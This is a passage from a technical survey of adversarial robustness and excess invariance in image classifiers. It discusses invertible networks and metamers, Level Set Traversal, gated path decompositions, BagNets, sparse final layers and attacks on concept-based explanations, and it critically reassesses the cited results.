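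*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) offers a rival explanation of why batch normalisation harms robustness. It argues that attacked images shift the channels' means and variances, so the running averages from training no longer match them. When the means and variances were computed from the test batch instead, a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, and its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. But this change makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. The gain counts as robustness only if it holds against an attacker who computes gradients through the batch's means and variances, and the size of the threat depends on whether that attacker controls one image or the whole batch. The explanation also doesn't extend to layer, group and instance normalisation, which did similar harm but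 keep no running averages.

A standard set of attacks reduces the risk of masking but does not remove it. For example, the gain from the *MeanSparse* operator persisted under AutoAttack and disappeared only under an attack adapted to that operator.

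## Features a classifier ignores, read from an invertible network

Removing batch normalisation changes how readily a network uses a faint pattern, but reveals nothing about usable patterns that the network ignores. A classifier that recognised zebras only by their stripes, for example, would still output "zebra" if someone replaced the animal with a striped sofa. This insensitivity to changes that matter is called excess invariance. It is hard to study in an ordinary network because the layers discard information about the input. The ReLU, the usual nonlinearity, turns every negative number into zero, pooling merges neighbouring values, and the final layer reduces thousands of activations to one score per class. Many different pictures end up with the same scores, and nobody can work back from the scores to list them.

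In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) removed this obstacle by building a classifier that discards no information until its last step. The information that the classifier ignores is then in a known set of output coordinates. An experimenter can read those coordinates, replace them, and run the network backwards to see the resulting image. In this work, a feature is one or more of these coordinates.

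### One picture, two reference points

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. For an image x, Jacobsen and colleagues define three such sets:

- The layer pre-image contains every x* with the same activations as x at a chosen layer.
- The logit pre-image contains every x* with the same logits.
- The label pre-image contains every x* that the network puts in the same class.

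Each set contains the one before it, because equal activations give equal logits and equal logits give equal labels. An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture x* that lies in one of these sets although a person would label it differently from x:

G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

G is the layer, the logits or the predicted label, and o is the person's label. The more familiar perturbation-based example changes the network's label but not the person's.

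The same picture can make a network look too sensitive or too invariant, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose a picture looks like a dog to a person, but the network labels it "goose". The network looks too sensitive if the picture is compared with a photograph of a dog, because the network's answer has changed while the person's hasn't. If the picture is compared with a photograph of a goose, only the person's answer has changed, so the network looks too invariant. Finding such a picture therefore doesn't settle which property of the network caused the error.

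If only the label has to match, the definition is also too easy to satisfy. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues point out that any ordinary mistake would count, since a 3 that the network misreads as an 8 gets the same label as a real 8. They avoid this by limiting the size of the change. Jacobsen and colleagues set no such limit, but their attack requires every logit to match.

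### A network that runs backwards

The fully invertible RevNet of Jacobsen and colleagues consists of steps that a computer can undo. The main step splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs

a and b + g(a)

where g is a small network of any kind. To undo the step, one computes g(a) from the first half and subtracts it from the second, so g itself need not be invertible. Where an ordinary network would shrink its feature maps by pooling, this one rearranges the values into more channels. An image made of d numbers therefore gives an output of d numbers.

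An ordinary classifier would multiply these numbers by a matrix of weights to get the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues removed the matrix and read the logits from C of the outputs, one per class. They call these z_s, for "semantic", and call the remaining d − C outputs z_n, the "nuisance" variables. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with 1,000 classes there are 149,528 nuisance variables, none of which affects the predicted class.

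A diagnosis of this network would matter little if the network were a poor classifier. On ImageNet, its error was close to that of two standard networks and clearly above that of ResNet50:

| Network | Error, first guess | Error, best five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully invertible RevNet | 29.50% | 11.30% |
| VGG19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
| ResNet18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| ResNet50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |

### Metameric sampling

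The attack that this design makes possible takes four steps:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits, z_s.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z_n.
3. Join the two sets of numbers into one output.
4. Run the network backwards on that output to get a picture.

Jacobsen and colleagues call the result a metamer, a term from vision science for physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. It has exactly the same logits as A. If the logits contained all the information about the class, the metamer would show the same kind of object as A, perhaps in B's setting or style.

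Instead, the metamers looked like B. On MNIST and ImageNet, the researchers could combine the logits of almost any image with the visible content of almost any other, though the results sometimes had coloured artefacts. On ImageNet, the visible object changed while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The paper supports this with example images, but reports no human study or count of failures.

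In another experiment, the relevant property had an exact definition. The network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, and it classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Yet in the plane through a point and its metamer, one could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

A classifier can ignore a coordinate that affects the correct answer and still score perfectly on ordinary points. Suppose it measures distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate. On the outer sphere, a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, so the distance without it is √(100 − 1), or about 9.95, far above the halfway mark of 5.5. But an attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and raise its last coordinate until the true distance is 10, and the classifier will still label it "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues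 built a classifier of this kind and found that its accuracy was perfect on ordinary points but fell to chance on the altered ones.

The 149,528 nuisance variables might dominate the appearance of the pictures simply because they far outnumber the 1,000 logits, whatever values the logits hold. A further test on MNIST answers this objection. The researchers trained a second classifier to identify the digit from the nuisance variables alone, and its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the logits. The ignored variables therefore contained enough information to identify nearly every digit. This is better evidence of excess invariance than the metamers, because it doesn't depend on the choice of reference point.

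### Why cross-entropy leaves information unread

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Jacobsen and colleagues describe its weakness in terms of mutual information. I(y; z) is the number of bits that knowing z reveals about the label y, and ten equally common digits give a label of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Because an invertible network loses nothing,

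I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about the label that the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy raises the first term. When the logits identify every training digit, the first term has reached 3.32 bits and the last is zero. The nuisance variables may still be enough to identify the label on their own, from other properties of the picture, but the loss does not train the network to use them. If new data lack the property that the logits depend on, the network fails even though the information it needs is still there.

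Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds an opponent:

min over θ, max over φ of [ −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ(z_s) + Σ yᵢ log qᵢ(z_n) ]

Here p is the class probabilities from the logits, θ is the network's weights, and q is the class probabilities from a nuisance classifier with weights φ. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy. The second grows as the nuisance classifier gets better at predicting the label from z_n. The nuisance classifier is trained to raise this second sum and the main network to lower it, which the main network can do only by moving information about the class out of z_n. A further term, based on how probable z_n is under a simple distribution, encourages the two sets of variables to be independent.

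A theorem describes how the logits should then behave on data that have shifted since training. It makes three assumptions:

- Training has succeeded completely, so that z_n contains no information about the label.
- The shift doesn't make z_n more informative about the label.
- On the shifted data, knowing z_n doesn't make z_s more informative, so I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s).

The proof applies the equation above with the two sets of variables exchanged. On the shifted data,

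I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The first two assumptions make I(y; z_n) zero, and the third limits the other term to I(y; z_s). Since the logits can't contain more information than the image they come from, the two quantities must be equal, so the logits keep all the information about the label that the shifted images contain.

The proof doesn't establish the printed theorem's further claim that the information in the logits equals the information in the original training images. If a shift replaced every image with a blank one, all three assumptions could hold, but the logits would carry no information. Informative logits also don't guarantee accuracy. If a shift swapped the logit patterns of two digits, the information would be preserved, but the network would misclassify both digits.

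### Tests of the new loss

With the new loss, metamers on MNIST changed only the style of a digit and not its identity. The logits' test error was 0.38%, almost the same as before, while a classifier trained on the nuisance variables now made 27.70% errors, compared with 90% for guessing among ten digits. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the nuisance variables still contained at least about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of information about the label. Jacobsen and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that they had removed most of this information, and the theorem's first assumption did not hold in the experiment meant to illustrate it.

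The more demanding test used shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST with a planted cue. In one variant, the position of a single pixel at the left border gave away the digit. In the other, each digit had its own kind of background texture. The researchers removed the pixel at test time, or paired textures with digits at random. Every network had almost no errors before the change, and these error rates after it:

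| Planted cue | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible, cross-entropy | Invertible, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border pixel | 73.80% | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Background texture | 87.83% | 73.71% | 59.99% |

The paper reports that the new method improves on the ResNet by about 38 and 28 points, but the two differ in both loss and architecture. When only the loss changes, the gains are 22 and 14 points. The results still support the diagnosis well, because the cross-entropy networks misread most digits after one pixel was removed, even though the digits were clearly visible. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the opponent from that of the independence term, and the new loss was not tested on photographs.

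### Networks that cannot be inverted

To check that the failure was not peculiar to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet152. They started from one picture and used 3,000 gradient steps to bring its 1,000 logits close to those of another. This worked, but it is weak evidence of invariance because the procedure is also a targeted adversarial attack on the starting picture, with no limit on the change. It would also succeed against a network that was merely too sensitive. An ordinary network has no complete z_n on which to train a second classifier, so the decisive MNIST test can't be run on it.

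Examining a classifier's final layer is a partial substitute for using an invertible network. The final layer multiplies an activation vector f by a weight matrix W, so adding any vector ν with Wν = 0 to f leaves every logit unchanged. These vectors form the null space of W. ResNet50 has 2,048 activations before its 1,000 logits, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) remove the part of f that lies in the null space and examine how the meaning changes. To do this, they use a linear map from the classifier's activations to those of CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in one space. If the removal moves the mapped vector further from CLIP's vector for "an image of a porcupine", the final layer was ignoring something about porcupines.

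By this measure, ResNet50 left more information about the class unused than DinoViT, a transformer with self-supervised pretraining. The amount varied widely between classes and was among the highest for porcupines and sports cars. Yadid and colleagues also pushed sports-car activations towards "jellyfish" within the null space, using steps that caused the same overall change in each network. The angle to the phrase changed by 12.0 degrees for ResNet50 and 5.0 degrees for DinoViT, while the logits stayed fixed.

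The method names the ignored content, while metameric sampling leaves the viewer to name it. But it covers only one layer, and an altered activation vector may not correspond to any real picture. The names also depend on CLIP and on the linear map, whose output had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true CLIP vectors. The five networks differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made DinoViT better.

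Models that combine vision with language can also fail to use information they have encoded. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 test samples on which three such models were all confidently wrong and barely responded to changes in the picture, although their vision components had encoded the region that changed. In these samples the failure occurs after the vision component, but 11 samples do not show how common it is.

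### Does reducing sensitivity increase invariance?

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore every change within a budget. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this must cause excess invariance if the budget is large enough, because norms are a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. A network that ignores all changes of that size will give both photographs the same label, and a network trained for a smaller budget may still react to the noise. To avoid the problem, a distance would have to place every picture closer to others of its own class than to any of another class. Anyone with such a distance could already classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

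They tested the argument on MNIST, where networks withstand much larger changes than on photographs. An automated search took a digit, found the closest training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and made the digit look more like that image, within a set limit on the change. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With an L∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the handmade ones.

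Robust networks tended to miss these changes. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label for 33% of the edits that had changed how people labeled the digit, while a network adversarially trained at that budget gave it for none. The search had succeeded on only about a fifth of the digits at this budget, so these percentages are based on few pictures. But the pattern held across a range of networks. Agreement with people fell as the training budget grew, and even training budgets below 0.1 reduced it somewhat.

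The same edits exposed a problem with a defence proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated edits, the defence kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some changes within the 0.4 limit turned one digit into another.

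Such a network can still do well on the test set because MNIST contains what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 even under large perturbations, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. The dataset's digits are centred and upright, so it includes few examples where this shortcut fails. Adding rotations and shifts during training improved agreement with people, but the networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

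It is less clear how far this extends to photographs. A budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Some defences for that dataset have aimed at 32/255, which is large enough for a perturbation to change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label, which suggests that the conflict begins at 8/255. The argument also applies only to final labels. Tramèr and colleagues cite an opposite finding for logits, which is that in robust networks it is hard to find two pictures of different classes with nearly the same logits.

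### Level Set Traversal

A level set is the collection of inputs to which a network gives the same confidence for a class. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a way to move through these sets that needs only gradients, so it works on ordinary convolutional networks and transformers. Given a source picture, say a goose, and a target picture, say a terrier, their Level Set Traversal algorithm repeats the following steps up to 400 times on ImageNet:

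1. Find the direction Δ from the current picture to the target.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the label "goose".
3. Remove from Δ the part that lies along g, leaving Δ − (Δ·g / ‖g‖²) g, and move 1% of that distance.
4. Add a small step against g to restore any lost confidence.
5. Stop if the confidence in "goose" has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value.

The gradient rules out only one of 150,528 directions, so a step can almost always move closer to the target. If nothing interfered, 400 steps that each covered 1% of the remaining distance would cover about 98% of the original distance.

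Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm from about 1,000 ImageNet pictures towards five targets each. It produced images that looked like the targets while the networks remained confident of the source class. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image. By contrast, on the line between a picture altered by an ordinary targeted attack and a real picture of the target class, confidence in that class dropped almost to zero. Because the high-confidence lines led from each source towards every target tried, they describe the level sets as star-like, with perhaps as many arms as there are pictures of other classes.

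They also measured the average confidence in the source class over triangles with the source image at one corner and two final images at the others. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, LPIPS measures visible difference, and the robust networks were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Largest pixel difference from target | LPIPS from target | Confidence at source | Confidence along line | Confidence over triangle |
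|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.746 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.116 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.821 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the triangles that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse. The ResNet-50 figures fit this conclusion, but the DeiT-S figures are mixed. The triangles are also hard to interpret because their interiors contain blends of three pictures, and a blend of a goose, a terrier and a meerkat has no correct label. The distances from the target are evidence for the opposite conclusion, since the algorithm stopped further from the target for the robust networks, and the final images sometimes showed traces of the source.

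The ordinary ResNet-50 also illustrates the reference-point problem. Its final images differ from the target by at most 0.046 per value on average, or about 12/255. Each is a terrier image with a nearly invisible perturbation that makes the network classify it as a goose, which is how excess sensitivity is usually described. The new finding is that a straight path leads from each image back to the goose, and the network's confidence stays high along it.

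A simple model shows how the two faults can be linked. In this model, the network is an invertible matrix whose strongest response to a unit change is σ_max and whose weakest is σ_min. If the ratio between them is 1,000, scaling the matrix so that σ_max is 1 makes σ_min 0.001, and the output hardly reacts to changes in the weakest direction. Scaling it so that σ_min is 1 makes σ_max 1,000, and tiny changes in the strongest direction have huge effects. While the ratio stays the same, reducing one fault worsens the other, but a training method that lowered the ratio could reduce both.

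### Newer searches for ignored changes

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by lowering the loss for the correct label while keeping the picture at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of 16, the attacked network still gave every picture its original label with almost complete confidence. A second network, standing in for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5% of the pictures. Five people in a pilot also did much worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success, and a network's robust accuracy was unrelated to its resistance to the attack.

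Random noise of the same size did more damage, leaving the second network about 15% correct, so the altered pictures had kept some recognisable structure. The share of altered pictures that kept their label in a second network fell from about 97% on MNIST to 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On photographs, these invariances are therefore largely specific to the individual network, which is evidence against the training loss fully explaining what a classifier ignores.

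Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) found in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* that robust training can make a network's invariances more like people's. They used an evolutionary search and a picture generator to find images that differed as much as possible from a reference at a chosen stage of the network, while preserving the response of one class's output unit. Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 categories. They recognised images from a robust ResNet50 more often than those from an ordinary one, whichever stage the search had used.

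The advantage shrank with depth. For the robust network, which was trained against L2 perturbations, people did best when the search maximised differences between pixels and worse when it maximised differences in deeper layers. The ordinary network showed the opposite pattern. When robust networks judged the images instead of people, a ResNet50 trained against L∞ perturbations did not show the decline with depth. The generator was trained on natural pictures, so it favours recognisable images from any network. The responses were also preserved only approximately, falling by 34% on average in a test on the robust network.

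## Networks built so that each feature's contribution can be read

An invertible network shows which information a classifier does not use. It is less help with the information the classifier does use, because a logit does not show how much each property of the image contributed to it. Several groups have therefore designed networks whose output is a sum in which each term is the contribution of one identifiable part. That part, which serves as the feature, is a route through the layers in gated networks, a small patch of the image in BagNets, and a single last-layer activation in networks with a sparse final layer.

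### A ReLU network as a sum of paths

An ordinary ReLU network is already a sum of this kind, though an unwieldy one. Each ReLU acts as a gate, open to positive numbers and closed to negative ones. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, define a path as a route from one input value to the output through one hidden unit in each layer. A path p has an activity A(x, p), which is 1 if every gate along it is open for the image x and 0 otherwise. It also has a value v(p), the product of the weights along it. The output is then

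f(x) = sum over all paths p of x_p · A(x, p) · v(p)

where x_p is the input value at which the path starts. The image determines which paths are open, while the weights fix each path's value, which is the same for every image.

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden ReLU units, R and S. R receives x₁ + x₂, S receives −6x₁ + 5x₂, and the output is R − 2S after the ReLUs. A positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". For the input (1, 1), R receives 2 and is open, S receives −1 and is closed, and the output is 2. If an attacker moves each input by 0.2, to (0.8, 1.2), R still receives 2, but S receives 1.2 and opens.

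| Path | Value | Contribution at (1, 1) | Contribution at (0.8, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ through R | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| x₂ through R | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| x₁ through S | −6 × −2 = 12 | 0 | 9.6 |
| x₂ through S | 5 × −2 = −10 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Output | | 2.0 | −0.4 |

The paths through R contribute 2.0 in total both times, so the error comes entirely from the gate that the attack opened.

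Real networks have far too many paths to list. One with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units has 784 × 128⁴ of them, or about 210 billion. But the paths that two images share are easy to count. For each input, the count is the number of gates open for both images in the first layer, times the number in the second, and so on. If two images share 60 open gates in each of four layers, they share about 13 million paths per input. If they share 50, they share about 6 million. Losing a sixth of the shared gates roughly halves the shared paths, which can make modest differences between networks look large.

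A more serious difficulty is that the same weights set the values of paths and help determine which gates open. A first-layer weight, for example, affects the value of every path through it and the gates in all the later layers. The set of inputs for which a path is open can therefore be irregular. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives a small ReLU network in which one path is open for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, closed just above that, and open again from 2.5 to 3.5, so the path corresponds to no simple property of the input.

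### Separate networks for gates and weights

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) introduced the deep gated network, which consists of two networks with the same layout but separate weights. The feature network opens and closes the gates, and the value network computes the output using those gates instead of its own. The paper presents this as an idealised model for studying gates, not as a replacement for ordinary networks.

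This separation lets researchers test which job matters more. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe, an ordinary convolutional network reached 80.32% accuracy. A value network trained from scratch reached 79.68% with frozen copies of that network's gates, and 67.09% with frozen random gates. Learned gates therefore closed about 95% of the gap between random gates and the full network.

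The value network does not need the image as input. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, gave it a constant input of ones and also shuffled the order in which its layers received their gates. A gated ResNet scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10 with both changes and 93.8% with neither. They conclude that looking for meaningful pictures in the value network's hidden layers is pointless. When the input is constant, the image, and so any adversarial perturbation of it, can affect the output only through the gates.

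In the original design, the feature network still contained ReLUs, so its gates were no easier to describe than before. The deep linearly gated network removes those ReLUs, so each gate opens when a weighted sum of the pixels is positive. The gate's boundary is therefore a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the input space in two. In a fully connected network, multiplying the layers' weight matrices together gives the pixel weights, which a researcher can display as an image. A path has one gate per layer and is open only when all of them are open. The inputs that open it always form a single convex region.

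The price is accuracy, as these test results from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues show:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, linearly gated | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, linearly gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 87.0% | 73.4% | 61.5% |
| ResNet | 94.0% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 62.5% |

According to the 2021 paper, the design recovers more than 83.5% of ordinary performance. That figure is a ratio, and the gap in performance is up to 12 percentage points. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, narrows the gap for VGG to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on CIFAR-100. But max-pooling is nonlinear, so a gate in that version no longer has a single flat boundary.

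### What adversarial training does to the gates

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) applies this design to adversarial examples. It compares linearly gated networks trained normally with ones trained adversarially using PGD, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

One comparison concerns the distance between the images and the hyperplanes. For a gate with pixel weights w and offset b, the smallest L∞ change to an image x that can flip the gate is

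|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a gate has 784 weights with an average size of 0.05, which add up to 39.2. If the weighted sum for some image is 12, flipping the gate takes a change of about 0.31 per pixel, just beyond the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. If the weighted sum is 6, a change of 0.15 is enough. The study found that adversarial training leaves the hyperplanes further from the images, as one would expect if robustness comes from gates that are hard to flip.

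Distance from the hyperplanes can also be misleading. A hard gate has no useful gradient, so Lakshminarayanan and Singh train with a soft one, 1/(1 + e^(−10q)), where q is the gate's input. At q = 1, this gate passes on about 1/5,500 as much gradient as at q = 0, so images far from the hyperplanes may also benefit from gradient masking.

The study also compares the hyperplanes with the principal components of the data, the directions along which the images vary most. It reports a resemblance under both kinds of training, but the evidence consists of heatmaps, which don't establish how much closer the resemblance is under one kind than the other.

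The most interesting comparison is between active subnetworks, the sets of paths that are open for images of each class. According to the study, an attack on an ordinarily trained network pushes an image into paths that another class uses, and adversarial training prevents much of this overlap. The tables contain exceptions to several patterns that the text describes as universal. On clean images, the classes also share more of their paths in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones. At most, then, adversarial training stops attacks from increasing the overlap, rather than giving each class a separate subnetwork.

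Even that conclusion is tentative. The fully connected robust network classified only 66.4% of clean images correctly, so some of its unusual gating may reflect a poor fit to the data rather than robustness. An ordinarily trained network stopped at the same clean accuracy would be a better control. Overlap is also only a correlation. With this architecture, researchers could run a stronger test by running the value network on an attacked image, restoring the clean gates one layer at a time, and seeing when the correct label returns.

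### Evidence summed over small patches

A path is a precise unit, but it has no obvious meaning to a person. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, which instead split the score into contributions from different parts of the image. BagNets are ResNet-50 networks with most of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, which don't take input from neighbouring positions. Each position in the last convolutional layer is therefore computed from a patch of only 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, depending on the version. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the corresponding region is 483 pixels wide according to *DetectorGuard* (2021), more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input.

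The network computes 2,048 activations for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. The logit for a class is the average of its scores over all the patches, so a map of those scores shows each patch's exact contribution. Most heatmaps for ordinary networks are only estimates. The design also ignores how distant parts are arranged, so a picture of several loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

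This approach classified ImageNet images well. With patches of 17×17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image's area, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 80.5% of the time, which matches AlexNet. With 33×33 patches, this rose to 87.6%. The ResNet50 that Jacobsen and colleagues used for comparison reached about 92%.

The highest-scoring patches show which features BagNets use. They recognise the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold up their catch. They identify book jackets by the text on them, and so mistake printed T-shirts and websites for books. They classified one photograph labelled "cleaver" as "Granny Smith" because of the green edges of sliced cucumber. These features are visible and easy to name. Unlike the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, they are wrong because they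 predict the label without belonging to the object.

Small patches also limit some attacks. *PatchGuard* (2020) and *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) use BagNet-like networks against an attacker who may change one small area of the image in any way. If the network's patches start at every pixel, an attacked square 32 pixels wide touches 48 × 48 = 2,304 of the 43,264 patches of size 17, or about 5%. A defence must also limit the size of each patch's score, or one extreme score could dominate the average. The design has no such advantage against the usual L∞ attacker, who can change every patch.

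### Texture or local shape?

Researchers have often cited BagNets as evidence that convolutional networks recognise texture rather than shape. Brendel and Bethge supported a similar view with scrambled images that kept local statistics but destroyed their overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these images, although people found many of them hard to recognise. The best-known evidence for texture bias comes from a separate experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that networks tended to classify the images by texture.

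In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that texture covered the background of the mixed pictures as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They destroyed global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid.

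| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

Rearranging tiles about 75 pixels wide barely affected the basic ResNet50, which agrees with the BagNet results. It did badly when the tiles were about 37 pixels wide, so it relied on structure at roughly the scale of an eye or a wheel. Both papers describe the evidence as local, but they disagree about what to call it. A BagNet can't settle the question, because a 33-pixel patch can contain both a texture and a small shape.

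The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven, however. By the measures of Burgert and colleagues, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from the shuffle being the stronger treatment. The evidence for the effect of modern training is firmer, since all the networks were tested on the same shuffled images. Because of that effect, a diagnosis of an older ResNet50 may not describe a recent one, even when the architecture is unchanged.

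### Twenty features per class

The readable sum in an ordinary network's final layer is a long one, with 2,048 activations behind each logit in a ResNet-50. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the rest of a trained network as it was and replaced this layer with one in which most weights are zero. They used the elastic net, a standard statistical method that adds a penalty to the usual error:

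λ [ α‖β‖₁ + (1 − α)‖β‖₂² / 2 ]

Here β is the list of weights, λ sets the penalty's strength, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The first part penalizes the absolute size of each weight, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The second part keeps the remaining weights small and makes the solution more stable when features are correlated.

About 20 activations per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. Wong and colleagues tested whether the largest weights accounted for the network's behaviour by measuring accuracy with only the ten largest per class, and then with those ten removed.

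| Final layer | All features | Top ten only | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

The ten most important features account for most of the network's decision when the layer is sparse. A list of the top ten would be misleading for the ordinary layer, because the network does almost as well without those features as with them alone.

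They then tested whether people could use this information. In each of about 1,000 tasks, a crowd worker saw pictures representing five features of an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both layers draw on the same 2,048 activations, so individual features were no clearer in the sparse layer, but five of them represented its whole decision far better.

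Another experiment came closer to finding the feature responsible for a mistake. For more than 30% of the sparse network's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single activation to zero corrected the answer, which shows that the mistake depended on that activation. In 70.7% of cases, workers who saw such an image alongside a picture of the feature judged that the feature was present, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In 60.1% of cases, they judged it a better match than the top feature of the correct class. Many of these errors were therefore reasonable responses to something in the picture. However, the photographs were unaltered, and an adversarial perturbation could activate the same feature without adding anything a person would recognise.

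### When the names are wrong

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that its terms mean anything. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that pictures of a standard vision network's features are often hard to parse. They used an adversarially trained network instead for the illustrations in their main text.

A concept bottleneck model is designed to avoid this problem by fixing the meanings in advance. One part of the network, g, turns the image x into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "red wing" or "bone spur". A second part, f, predicts the class from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis could look for the concept that the model got wrong.

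Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the explanation and left the answer alone. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise the change from g(x) to g(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the predicted class unchanged

An adversarial change to an image can erase a concept that was present, introduce one that was absent, or do both at once. In one illustration, the concept scores for an altered knee X-ray indicate severe bone spurs, while the predicted grade of disease stays the same. A doctor who trusted those scores might then recommend needless treatment.

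An attack can change the concepts a model reports without changing the class it predicts. Suppose two concepts have equal weight, a score above 0.5 counts as present, and the model gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If an attack swaps the scores, the weighted sum and the class stay the same, but the explanation lists the wrong concept. This can happen because the concept scores are sensitive to small changes in the image, and some changes in the scores don't affect the class, much as changes in the null space of an ordinary final layer don't affect its output.

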